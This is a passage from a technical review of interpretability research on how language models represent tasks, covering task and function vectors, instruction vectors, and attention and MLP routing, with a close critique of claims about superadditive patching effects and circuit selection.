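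Researchers may be able to find the causal heads without patching each one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts a head's output from its average attention between pairs of words. The difference between the predicted and actual outputs measures how much the head is responding to the particular context. The paper reports that choosing heads by the size of this difference, and inserting the differences themselves, transfers tasks about as well as choosing heads by patching, and needs only one forward pass. A large difference doesn't show that a head causes the behaviour, so the causal evidence still comes from inserting the vector.

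### Task representations that come and go

The experiments so far mostly take a vector from the last token of the prompt, so they don't show whether the model keeps a task representation throughout. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, provide the strongest evidence that it does not. They used prompts with alternating "Q:" and "A:" lines, and extracted task vectors from the colon after "A", just before each answer. They then tried extracting them from the other tokens that every prompt shares: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A".

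In the Gemma 3 models, vectors from the colon before the answer restored the task in most cases, and worked better with more examples. Vectors from the other tokens restored almost nothing. Yet at all of these tokens, a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained with almost perfect accuracy, compared with 7% for guessing. Different tasks use different words, which makes this easier, but accuracy stayed high among nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary. So information about the task persists throughout the prompt, but a form that can make the model perform the task appears just before each answer and then fades.

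Li and colleagues call the persistent information inert, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They tested whether the information could start a task when copied from one token, not whether the model uses it when it has the full prompt. They also tested only formatting tokens, whereas the heads that write function vectors attend mainly to the example answers. Even when its training excluded the colon before the answer, the classifier identified every single-answer task from that colon. The persistent and transferable representations therefore overlap, and in some cases a vector from the colon after "Q" could partly restore a task.

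The active representation can also cover only part of the task. One prompt asks for an antonym, a capital and a French translation in turn, so that "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the colon restored only the first answer. The researchers then copied vectors from the commas between the answers into the matching commas of a prompt without examples. This restored 20 to 46% of the answers immediately after the comma, depending on the model, but almost none of the later ones. Vectors from the colon had no effect when copied into the commas. The models seem to form a representation of each subtask when they reach it.

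For some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, however, a single vector from the colon supported several words of output. The same tokens and methods also don't work equally well in every model. Function vectors showed the same pattern as task vectors in Qwen3, but Li and colleagues could not get them to induce tasks in Gemma 3. They suspect the vectors were too weak compared with Gemma's large residual-stream values.

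Two counting tasks transferred poorly even though they needed only one word of output. When the Gemma models were asked how many of three words name a colour, their accuracy improved greatly with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep track of several words, and the information it needs may be spread over several positions or layers. Overwriting the vector at one layer could also erase information that earlier layers had computed about the query.

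A failed transfer therefore has more than one possible explanation, and these experiments all intervene on one layer at a time. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that the model processes the examples, stores the task once and uses that stored representation until it has finished. They are compatible with the task being strongly localized at a particular token for a particular answer.

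The evidence on dimensions is equally mixed. Li and colleagues reduced the vectors at the key colon to the 20 directions in which they varied most. The classifier still identified the simpler tasks almost perfectly, but its accuracy on list operations fell from 74.5% to 34.8%. Even for the simpler tasks, being able to tell them apart using 20 dimensions doesn't show that those dimensions are enough to make the model perform them.

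### What a single vector can encode

Theory also gives reasons to expect one vector to work less well than several examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which fits the sums that researchers later measured in function vectors. If so, inserting the vector would resemble giving the model one blended example instead of several separate ones.

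A very simple linear model shows what blending can lose. Let the model answer a query $q$ by comparing it with each example input $x_i$ and adding up the example outputs $y_i$ in proportion to the match:

$$\hat y = \sum_i (x_i \cdot q)\, y_i$$

Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, and the examples are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). The query (1, 0) matches only the first example, so the answer is (0, 1), which is correct. If the two examples are added together to make the single example (1, 1) → (1, 1), the same query gives (1, 1), which is wrong, and every other query gives some multiple of (1, 1). Whatever weights are used to blend the examples, the outputs all lie on a single line.

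This limit need not apply when a model has already learned the task. A function vector for translating into French only has to identify the task, because the weights already store the translations. The limit should matter more when the examples define a mapping that the model has not learned, such as an arbitrary code. The model then needs the individual pairs, and a vector that sums them may not preserve them. Li and colleagues cite the same paper, along with work by Tikhonov and colleagues, as evidence that effective task vectors can be spread over several tokens.

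### Task vectors as features and as outputs of circuits

A function vector is a feature, or at least contains some, judged by its content. It encodes a property of the ongoing computation, and adding it has the effect one would expect if the model used that direction to represent the task. But it probably combines several features. Function vectors for antonyms also encode the language and format of the prompt, and task vectors for antonyms differ somewhat when other subtasks follow. Neither extraction method separates these parts.

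The same vector is also the output of a circuit. Earlier attention heads pass information between the examples, and a later group of heads reads the examples and writes the vector at the last token. This part of the circuit looks much the same for many tasks, at least at the level of whole heads. In GPT-J, the same ten heads wrote a different vector for each of three tasks: antonyms, capitals and translation. If each task also has its own circuit, most of the evidence for it will have to come from the components that read the vector.

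## Instruction vectors and the claim that they select circuits

Most of the task representations described so far come from prompts with worked examples, but a prompt can also specify a task with a written instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from prompts with short instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues (ACL 2026) take their instruction vector from an earlier point in the prompt, using the residual-stream activation at the last token of the instruction, before the model processes the query.

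They conclude that instruction vectors are circuit selectors, meaning that the vector's value determines which pathway through the later layers carries out the task. A pathway is a route from an input token to the output through particular heads and MLP blocks. They support this with patching experiments, which suggest that instruction vectors exist and that their effects aren't simply additive, and with a separate method that traces the pathways.

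### Patching the end of an instruction

The experiments use OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. The SFT model has also learned from example answers to instructions, and the DPO model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The main tasks come in pairs that share queries. Given an adjective, the model has to state either its comparative form or its antonym, so "big" could call for "bigger" or "small". Given an animal, it has to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a language model to write roughly 200 queries per task and checked them by hand. They also took four tasks, including counting objects and spotting sarcasm, from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests.

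They save the vectors at the instruction's final punctuation mark and patch them into the run with only a filler token and the query, overwriting the filler's vector at one or more layers. The saved vectors come from before the query, so they can't contain information about it. If they help the model answer correctly, the model must have computed something about the task "eagerly", before it processed the query.

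The main measure is the rise in the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. In the 1B models, the best patch of one or two layers raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.04 to 0.17 on the four main tasks. These gains are modest, since moving an answer from second to first place would add 0.5. In the 1B SFT model, the best gain rounded to zero on all four BIG-bench tasks, although the answer's logit rose by up to 3.16 on one of them. The patch evidently supplies some information about the instruction, but these gains are too small to support the paper's description of it as "sufficient instruction information".

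Li and colleagues found that a transferable task representation forms just before each answer. The two findings are compatible, because the model could store something about an instruction early and convert it into another form when it answers.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a linear probe on instruction vectors from 200 rephrasings of each instruction, and it identified the task with more than 98% accuracy. As with other task probes, differences in wording could explain this accuracy.

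### When two layers do more than their sum

For some pairs of layers, patching both had a much larger effect than patching either alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call instruction vectors superadditive, which they define as

$$f(i, j) \ge f(i) + f(j)$$

where $f(i)$ is the effect of patching layer $i$ and $f(i, j)$ is the effect of patching both layers at once.

Their appendix lists the ten best patches for each model and task. A few of these lists contain enough numbers to check the inequality. The cases below all come from 1B models, and the sums are calculated from the listed averages.

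| Model and task | Measure | Layers | Each alone | Sum | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, flying | Rank | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 each | at most 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Base, colour | Rank | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DPO, antonym | Rank | 0 and 3 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| SFT, sarcasm | Logit | 13 and 14 | 0.19 and −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SFT, implied yes or no | Logit | 13 and 14 | 0.29 and 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
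| Base, antonym | Logit | 3 and 5 | −5.42 and −6.17 | −11.59 | −6.29 |

The first row is clearly superadditive. Neither single layer made the top ten, where the lowest score was 0.05, so their scores can't sum to much more than 0.10. In the second, third and fifth rows, the pair scores less than the sum of its single layers. These rows are a biased sample, because a single layer makes the top ten only if it works well by itself, which leaves the pair less room to improve. But they show that superadditivity is not a general property of instruction vectors.

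The last row satisfies the inequality trivially, because both layers' effects are negative. Patching both layers lowers the answer's logit more than patching either one, but the sum of their separate effects is lower still. Ties also satisfy the inequality. On antonyms in the SFT model, layer 3 alone and layers 3 and 15 together both score 0.14. Layer 15 is the last layer, so little or nothing after it could use the second patch.

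The statistical test in the paper doesn't resolve this. For each top-ten patch, Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored 100 prompts as 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, and reported t values of around −1,000 with p-values close to zero. Those values fit a comparison of the scores with 50, when half would be 0.5. If the inequality held on exactly half the prompts, that comparison would give

$$\frac{0.5 - 50}{\sqrt{0.25/99}} \approx -985$$

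which is a value that recurs in their tables. The tiny p-values then mean only that an average of zeros and ones is not 50.

The number of prompts on which the inequality held can be calculated from the t values. In the 1B SFT model, it held on 84 of 100 prompts for colour with layers 3 and 13, but on only 39 for flying with layers 3 and 7, a pair the paper uses as an example. Even a majority can be misleading, since the inequality held on 67 prompts for the DPO model's antonyms with layers 0 and 3, although the pair's average effect was only a third of the sum of the two layers' separate effects. A better test would calculate $f(i,j) - f(i) - f(j)$ for each prompt and compare the average with zero.

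### How the measure and the patches could produce the effect

Reciprocal rank can make additive effects look superadditive. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5 and ten other tokens have logits of 6.5. The answer is in eleventh place, with a reciprocal rank of 0.09. Two patches that each add 1 to its logit don't change its rank when applied separately, because 6 is still below 6.5. Together they raise the logit to 7, which puts the answer in first place, with a reciprocal rank of 1. The effects on the logit are exactly additive, but the reciprocal rank rises by 0.91 with both patches and not at all with either one alone.

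Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern in the logits, which don't have this threshold. However, they measure only the answer's logit, which also changes when all logits shift together. In the 1B base model, every patch of one or two layers lowered the average logit of the antonym by more than 5, yet patching layer 1 raised the antonym's reciprocal rank by 0.14, so the logits of competing tokens must have fallen even more. The paired tasks would have allowed them to measure a logit difference, such as the logit of "small" minus the logit of "bigger". The choice of measure has changed patching results before. When Zhang and Nanda patched factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject appeared much more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

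The two patches also overwrite the same position. If they are at layers 3 and 7, the filler's vector after layer 7 is the saved layer-7 vector, whatever the first patch did there. The first patch can therefore affect the answer only through what the query tokens read from the filler before layer 7. When a researcher patches only layer 3, the vector passes through the remaining layers without the instruction before it in the prompt, so it may change in a way that harms the answer. The second patch would remove that harm by replacing the vector.

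This could look like an interaction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the query tokens gain 0.10 from what they read between the two layers, lose 0.10 later by reading the spoiled vector, and gain 0.05 if they read the saved layer-7 vector there instead. Patching layer 3 alone then scores 0, patching layer 7 alone scores 0.05, and patching both scores 0.15, which is more than the separate scores' sum of 0.05 even though every contribution is additive. One possible control is to patch layer 3 and then restore the filler's original vector at layer 7, which would isolate the 0.10.

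Overwriting can also make the combined effect of two patches smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This happens when the patches supply much the same information, so the second adds little, as in the rows for colour and implied answers. The layers may really interact, but a superadditive score on this test is weak evidence that they do.

### Does superadditivity refute circuit graphs?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that a directed graph can't represent two variables that jointly determine a third, because each edge connects only two nodes. They therefore consider ordinary circuit discovery unreliable for instructions.

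A small example shows where this goes wrong. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and let

$$y = \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b - 1$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from zero, each cause alone has no effect and the two together have an effect of 1, so their effects are superadditive. A graph with one arrow from $a$ to $y$ and another from $b$ to $y$ still represents the calculation exactly. The arrows show which values $y$ depends on, and the formula at the node, which need not be a sum, specifies how they combine. A single MLP neuron with a ReLU, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes this $y$, so a transformer's computation graph contains many nodes that can behave this way.

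Scoring each arrow separately fails here because the scores don't add up to the total change. If we start from $a = b = 0$, both arrows score 0. If we start from $a = b = 1$, removing either input lowers $y$ by 1, so the scores add up to 2, but the total change is only 1. Gradient methods such as edge attribution patching have the same weakness, since both slopes are zero at $a = b = 0$.

The direction of the experiment therefore matters, as it did in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs two correct inputs. Bigoulaeva and colleagues restore information to a run that lacks it. In an experiment of this kind, restoring only one of the component's inputs has no effect, so each input looks useless when tested alone.

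Researchers who study circuits already treat nodes as doing more than adding their inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides circuits into AND, OR and "ADDER" gates. The paper traces much of the incompleteness of published circuits to OR gates, where one working input masks the effect of the other.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small also contains strong interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the name movers and their backups together lowers the preference for the correct name by 1.30, out of 2.57. The effects of removing these eleven heads one at a time add up to only 0.67. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the individual effects. The circuit's joint effect is superadditive because the heads are redundant, so losing each one matters more once the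 others are gone. Superadditivity alone doesn't identify the kind of interaction, since it occurs both when a researcher restores the inputs of an AND gate and when a researcher removes the inputs of an OR gate.

Other interactions match the connections in the circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds it, each head was less effective when the other was missing, as expected if the earlier heads supply a signal that the later ones pass on. The paper also found almost no interaction between the name movers and four of the backup heads, which fits poorly with the idea that those four take over when the name movers fail. The measures and groups of heads differ from those in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

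Bigoulaeva and colleagues are right about the narrower point that testing components one at a time can undervalue some of them. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that three heads in the indirect-object circuit, including two of the name movers, showed almost no effect under single-head patching but contributed in combination with others. This is a reason to patch or ablate groups of components, as Wang and colleagues did in their completeness tests, but not a reason to reject the graph.

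The paper also presents superadditivity as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis. But that hypothesis is about how a model stores features, and a model can store two features as directions and then apply a nonlinear function to them, as the neuron in the example does.

### Tracing paths through a locally linear model

Having set aside ordinary circuit discovery, Bigoulaeva and colleagues trace pathways without any interventions. Their method has five steps:

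1. Run the model on the full prompt. Replace each nonlinear function with a multiplication that gives the same result for this prompt. For an MLP block with ReLU and no biases, this gives

$$\text{MLP}(x) = x\, W_1 D\, W_2$$

   where $D$ multiplies each neuron by 1 if its input was positive and by 0 otherwise. Do the same for normalization, and keep the attention weights from this run.

2. Split each layer into routes. Information can stay at its position or move through one of $H$ heads, and can then go through the MLP block or around it, which makes $2(H+1)$ routes.

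3. For each head, follow only the $k$ positions that receive the most attention. In the main analysis, $k = 1$.

4. Multiply the maps along each path, apply the result to the starting vector of the token where the path begins, and convert the outcome into logits. Keep the path if the correct answer ranks among roughly the top 100 tokens.

5. For each head, record the share of prompts on which at least one of the paths kept from the instruction's last token runs through it.

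Step 3 makes the calculation feasible. With 16 heads, for example, a layer has 34 routes, and 16 layers have more than $10^{24}$ combinations, even before counting the choice of position. However, the method discards much of what some heads read. If a head divides its attention 40%, 35% and 25% among three positions, following only the first leaves out the other 60%.

The local maps also escape additivity less than they appear to. In the example above, the neuron is on when $a = b = 1$, so the local map is $y = a + b - 1$. This map gives both inputs the same positive slope and doesn't show that either input alone would produce no output. It is exact for that prompt but can't reliably predict what would happen with a different instruction, and claims about selection depend on such predictions. Attribution graphs, which also freeze attention, have a similar limit, but researchers usually test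 them with interventions afterwards.

In most tasks, more high-ranking paths started at the instruction's last token than at the other tokens examined. In the flying task, the instruction's first sentence is followed by "Print 'yes' or 'no'.", and even more paths started at the full stop after that first sentence. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the first complete statement of the task. For antonyms, though, when they followed two or three positions per head, the most paths started at the token just before the final full stop, in every model they tried. They suggest this is because antonyms are more open-ended. A simpler explanation is that this token is the end of the word "antonym", which names the task.

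### Do the two tasks use different heads?

As evidence for circuit selection, they report that early layers on these paths use nearly the same heads whatever the instruction, while later layers use different heads for different tasks. They interpret this to mean that a shared circuit builds the instruction vector, which then selects a circuit for the task.

The main text measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads active in both cases divided by the number active in either. If one set is heads A, B and C and the other is B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4. But the table there compares different values of $k$ for the same task. The comparison between tasks is in an appendix, and covers only the two adjective tasks. These are its results at the instruction's last token:

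| Model | Positions followed | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Base | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 3 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With one position per head, the overlap falls sharply after the early layers, then rises in the last six, where half to three quarters of the active heads are common to both tasks. With two or three positions, most of the drop in the middle layers disappears, and about two thirds of the heads the tuned models use there are common to both tasks. These runs were so slow that the researchers report only 20 prompts for two positions and 15 for three, compared with 100 for one. The results fit two overlapping sets of heads better than two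 separate circuits.

The tracing setting can matter more than the task. For a single adjective task, the heads found with $k=1$ and with $k=3$ had a similarity of only 0.16 to 0.35 in layers 4–5 and 14–15. That is lower than nearly every figure in the table, although the groups of layers differ. The paper also gives no baseline, such as the similarity between two rephrasings of the same instruction, so it is hard to say how much the change of task contributes to a value of 0.67.

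The filter in step 4 could create differences between the circuits by itself. It keeps paths that favour "bigger" for the comparative task and paths that favour "small" for the antonym task. Suppose a late head promotes comparative forms equally on both prompts. The filter would keep its paths for the comparative task but not for the antonym task, so the head would look specific to one circuit even though the model had run the same computation on both prompts.

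The paths are also similar in the early layers because both adjective instructions end with a full stop, and each path starts from the vector that the model looks up for the token. At the preceding token, where one instruction has "form" and the other the end of "antonym", the similarity in layers 0–2 with $k=1$ is at most 0.38. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the model performs a special kind of computation at the last token, but the shared full stop could account for at least part of the contrast between the two tokens.

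More fundamentally, the comparison counts heads on paths that begin at the instruction's full stop, so it doesn't measure how the model processes the query, which a selector should change. If the vector for "antonym" switched on a circuit for antonyms, the information in "big" should travel through different heads or neurons than it does under the other instruction.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the path analysis only on 1B models because of memory limits, and that tasks that people consider different may not be different for a model. They don't test the late heads by removing them, so it remains unknown whether the antonym task needs the heads that appear only on its own paths.

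### Does instruction tuning create the selector?

The paper claims that a base model can build the same instruction vectors but that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for making them select circuits. The middle-layer results in the table above fit this claim, because the base model has a higher similarity between tasks than the tuned models at every setting, for example 0.93 compared with 0.67 and 0.70 when the method follows two positions. The results for the last six layers don't fit it. At the same setting, the base model's similarity is 0.58 and the tuned models' is 0.75 and 0.83, so by this measure the base model separates the tasks more than the tuned models do.

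The patching results also suggest that an instruction vector can have an effect without tuning. On antonyms, the best patch of one or two layers raised the reciprocal rank by 0.16 in the 1B base model and 0.14 in the SFT model. On the flying task, the increases were 0.17 in the base model and 0.05 in the SFT model. The clearest case of superadditivity also comes from the base model. Scores from different models are hard to compare, however, because the answers start from different ranks.

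These results come from one pair of tasks in one small family of models. The shift in the middle layers may well be real, since it appears at every setting. A researcher could test whether it amounts to a new ability to select circuits by keeping the query fixed, replacing one instruction's vector with another's, and following the query's information through the later layers.

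## What it means to select a pathway

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call instruction vectors circuit selectors, but a task representation could select a pathway in several ways. Suppose the instruction asks for either the comparative or the antonym of "big". Head A reads "big", and a later head, B, reads A's output.

Different components may become active for each task, so that A and B produce the comparative while other heads produce the antonym. Or the same components may influence each other differently, with B responding strongly to A's output for one task and hardly at all for the other. Or the same components may do the same operation on different content; for example, B might copy any word it receives, and receive "bigger" for one task and "small" for the other.

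A researcher can test whether switching tasks changes only A's output or also its influence on B by making the same small change to A's output under both tasks and measuring how much B's output changes. Suppose each head outputs a single number, and B's output is half of A's. If A outputs 2 for the comparative and 4 for the antonym, B outputs 1 and 2. Adding 1 to A's output raises B's by 0.5 in both cases, so the tasks differ only in what A outputs. If the same change raised B's output by 0.5 for one task and 0.1 for the other, A's influence on B would depend on the task.

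| What the task changes | Same change to A under both tasks | Removing A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Which components are active | Affects the answer for one task only | Harms one task only |
| How components influence each other | B responds by different amounts | Can harm both tasks |
| The content they process | B responds by the same amount | Harms both tasks |

The choice of units matters here too, because a change in which neurons are active looks like a change in how one block responds to its input when the units are whole MLP blocks. A model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so the model as a whole always does the same operation on different content. The distinction between changing the operation and changing the content is therefore useful only for parts of the model.

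### How a vector changes what a head reads

If the weights are fixed, a task representation can change a route only by changing the numbers that the weights act on. In an attention head, the score that the reading position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is $s_j = x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top$. Adding a task vector $t$ at the reading position gives

$$(x_i + t)\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = s_j + t\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top$$

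The extra term can differ between positions. Suppose the head can read two positions with scores of 2 and 1, and $t$ lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score without $t$ | 2 | 1 |
| Weight without $t$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Added by $t$ | −1 | +2 |
| Score with $t$ | 1 | 3 |
| Weight with $t$ | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The head now takes most of its output from position 2. If the information it copies from there changes by 1, its output changes by 0.88, compared with 0.27 before, although no weight matrix has changed. If $t$ had added 2 to both scores, the attention weights would have stayed at 0.73 and 0.27, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

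Like the score itself, the extra term splits into one contribution from each feature in $x_j = \sum_k b_k d_k$:

$$t\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_k b_k\, (t\, W_{QK}\, d_k^\top)$$

So $t$ draws attention towards positions with particular features. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes such an arrangement, where a "pointer" at the reading position matches an "address" stored at an earlier position.

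The arithmetic is slightly more complicated in real models. Normalization rescales $x_i + t$ before the head reads it. If the head can also attend to its own position, $t$ appears in both the query and the key for that position. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between the two positions as well as on their content (*RoVE*, 2026). For any given distance, though, the extra term has the same form.

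Kamath and colleagues found a task feature that works this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). A limited set of heads carries information from features for "small" to features for "large", and these heads attend to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features in their queries. When the researchers weakened those features in the queries, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to suggest French synonyms of "small". *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) reports a similar redirection of attention in a model that processes sound. Its vector comes from the difference between an instruction to focus on the meaningful part of a recording and one to focus on all of it.

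When an attention head reads from a new position, later components can process its output as before and still produce a different answer, because the output now carries information from that position. Changing which position influences one step can therefore change the content passed to the next. A study that measures only late components may miss the step where the route changed.

### How a vector switches on a neuron

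A task vector can also open or close a route through an MLP block. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,\; x \cdot w + b)$, where the query contributes $q$ to the dot product, the task vector contributes $t \cdot w = 3$, and the bias $b$ is −3.

| Query's contribution $q$ | Neuron without $t$ | Neuron with $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without $t$, the neuron is off for both queries, so it passes no information about the query to later layers. Adding $t$ makes the neuron's value equal $q$. At the level of neurons, $t$ has activated a different component.

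But if the bias had been 0, the neuron would already have been on. Its values without $t$ would be 1 and 2, and with $t$ they would be 4 and 5. The task vector would add 3 in both cases and leave the neuron's response to the query unchanged. Whether a vector opens a route therefore depends on the state of the neuron as well as on the vector. (Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so a vector can strengthen or weaken a neuron's response by degrees.)

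In both derivations, the route depends on dot products between features and fixed weights, so a transformer computes its routes from features. A full explanation of a route therefore has to include the features that produced it, and attribution graphs with frozen attention do this only in part.

### Task vectors that need no new route

A task vector can also change the answer without changing any route. Suppose a head attends from position $i$ to itself with weight $a_{ii}$, and its attention weights stay fixed. Adding $t$ at position $i$ then makes the head write an extra $a_{ii}\, t\, W_{OV}$ there, which can raise the logits of suitable answers directly or through later layers.

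Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, present evidence that much of a task vector's effect works this way. They trained vectors by gradient descent to make a model answer correctly without examples. With these vectors added at its middle layer, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with about 37% for function vectors and for vectors taken from the residual stream. They then multiplied one trained vector by the $W_{OV}$ matrix of each later head, summed the results, and inserted the sum in place of the original vector. This restored much of the accuracy gain.

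They attribute the effect mainly to what the heads copy. However, the inserted sum could also have changed where the later heads attended, so the experiment doesn't rule out rerouting. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) includes a stricter test with a vector trained to improve reasoning. Adding the vector only to the values of one head, with the queries and keys unchanged, recovered the part of the benefit that passed through attention.

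Yang and colleagues also found that later layers transform their vectors almost linearly. For film reviews, they approximated the vector's effect on the final layer as a shift that was the same for every review. A vector rebuilt from this approximation worked about as well as the original at most layers. Such a shift can make "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words, but it can't determine which of the two fits a particular review. The model must already have had the information needed for that before the vector was added.

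This account would not be enough to explain antonyms, since no constant shift can turn "big" into "small" and also "hot" into "cold". The vectors were also trained, so they may work differently from the task representations a model forms on its own. Still, they show that successful transfer of a task vector is not, on its own, evidence that the vector selects a pathway.

### The same heads, different facts

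*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Each prompt states whether a small graph has an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. The two tasks use the same facts but ask different questions. One asks whether the first two arrows are both present, forming a path from A to C, and the other asks whether the direct arrow from A to C is present. If the path exists and the direct arrow doesn't, the two questions have opposite answers.

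The researchers followed three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later residual-stream vector, all at the last token. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To measure the influence of one site on a later one, they shifted the first site's output by two standard deviations in each direction, and calculated

$$I = \frac{z^+ - z^-}{4}$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the later site's values after the two shifts, also in standard deviations. The shifts follow a direction that separates the two tasks, and the rest of the model stays active, so $I$ includes indirect effects. A site's importance is how much the correct answer's lead in logits falls when its average output replaces its actual output.

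In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest model, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.011 to 0.024 and lowered its influence on the later residual-stream vector from 0.045 to 0.035. These differences are real, but the influences are small, since shifting H1 by a full standard deviation moved the later sites by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

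Mohapatra and Bassett also report that patterns of influence change more between tasks than patterns of importance do. For each model, they treated the six influence values as a vector and measured the angle between the two tasks' vectors, then did the same for the four importance values. The influence angle was larger by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12 in Qwen3-14B, but by only 0.83 degrees in Falcon-H1-7B.

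This comparison is less informative than it looks. The residual-stream vector accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of every importance profile, so the importance angle can hardly change. In Gemma, that vector's importance fell from 8.0 logits to 3.3, yet the importance angle was only 4 degrees. When the researchers compared the three heads alone, the influence angle was larger in two models and smaller in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

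### Switching the task from inside

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that keeps the written question the same. It uses Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B and two simpler tasks, one to decide whether the arrow in Fact 1 is present and the other to decide the same for Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett took the activations just before layer 12, from the fact number in the question to the end of the prompt, and averaged the difference between the two questions. They used only graphs on which both questions have the same answer, so that the difference would reflect the task and not the answer. They then added this average difference to the activations when the question was about Fact 1 and subtracted it when the question was about Fact 2.

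In both models, this edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions require opposite answers, and left it correct on all 512 prompts where they require the same one. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers. Because the facts come earlier in the prompt and attention only carries information forward, the edit could not have changed how the model stored the facts at their own positions, so it must have changed how later computation used them.

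The researchers then changed one fact at a time and measured how much the outputs of H2 and H3 changed. The written question was always about Fact 1. The table gives the mean squared response before and after the edit.

| Model and head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
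| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Each head's response to Fact 2 after the edit is almost as large as its response to Fact 1 before it, or slightly larger. We would expect this if the same heads did the same operation on different content. Most other late heads also switched to the new fact. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a shift towards the fact the edit selects, the median score among heads in the last third of the layers after the edit was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

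A head that carried only the final answer would show the same pattern, since Fact 1 determines the answer before the edit and Fact 2 determines it afterwards. The results for late heads therefore don't show where the model chooses between the facts. An earlier head could have started to attend to Fact 2, as in the derivation above, and passed that fact's value on to later heads that work as before.

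No single head tested accounts for the switch. The researchers kept the edit in place but restored one head's output to its unedited value. In Gemma, the edit had shifted the difference between the two answers by 18.0 logits. Restoring H2 reversed 1.1% of that shift, and restoring H3 reversed 1.6%. In Qwen, the figures were 0.6% and 1.4% of a 48.2-logit shift. This is weak evidence that these heads are unimportant, because restoring one head leaves the new task information everywhere else, and other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of such compensation when they changed where some heads attended. Freezing the attention of the other heads more than halved the number of heads they had to change to get the same effect.

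### Does the influence change too?

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the edit changed how H2 affects H3. They nudged H2 in two directions on each prompt and recorded H3's response. From these responses they built two linear maps, one without the edit and one with it, that predict changes in H3 from changes in H2. Then they replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different, and used the maps to predict how H3 would respond.

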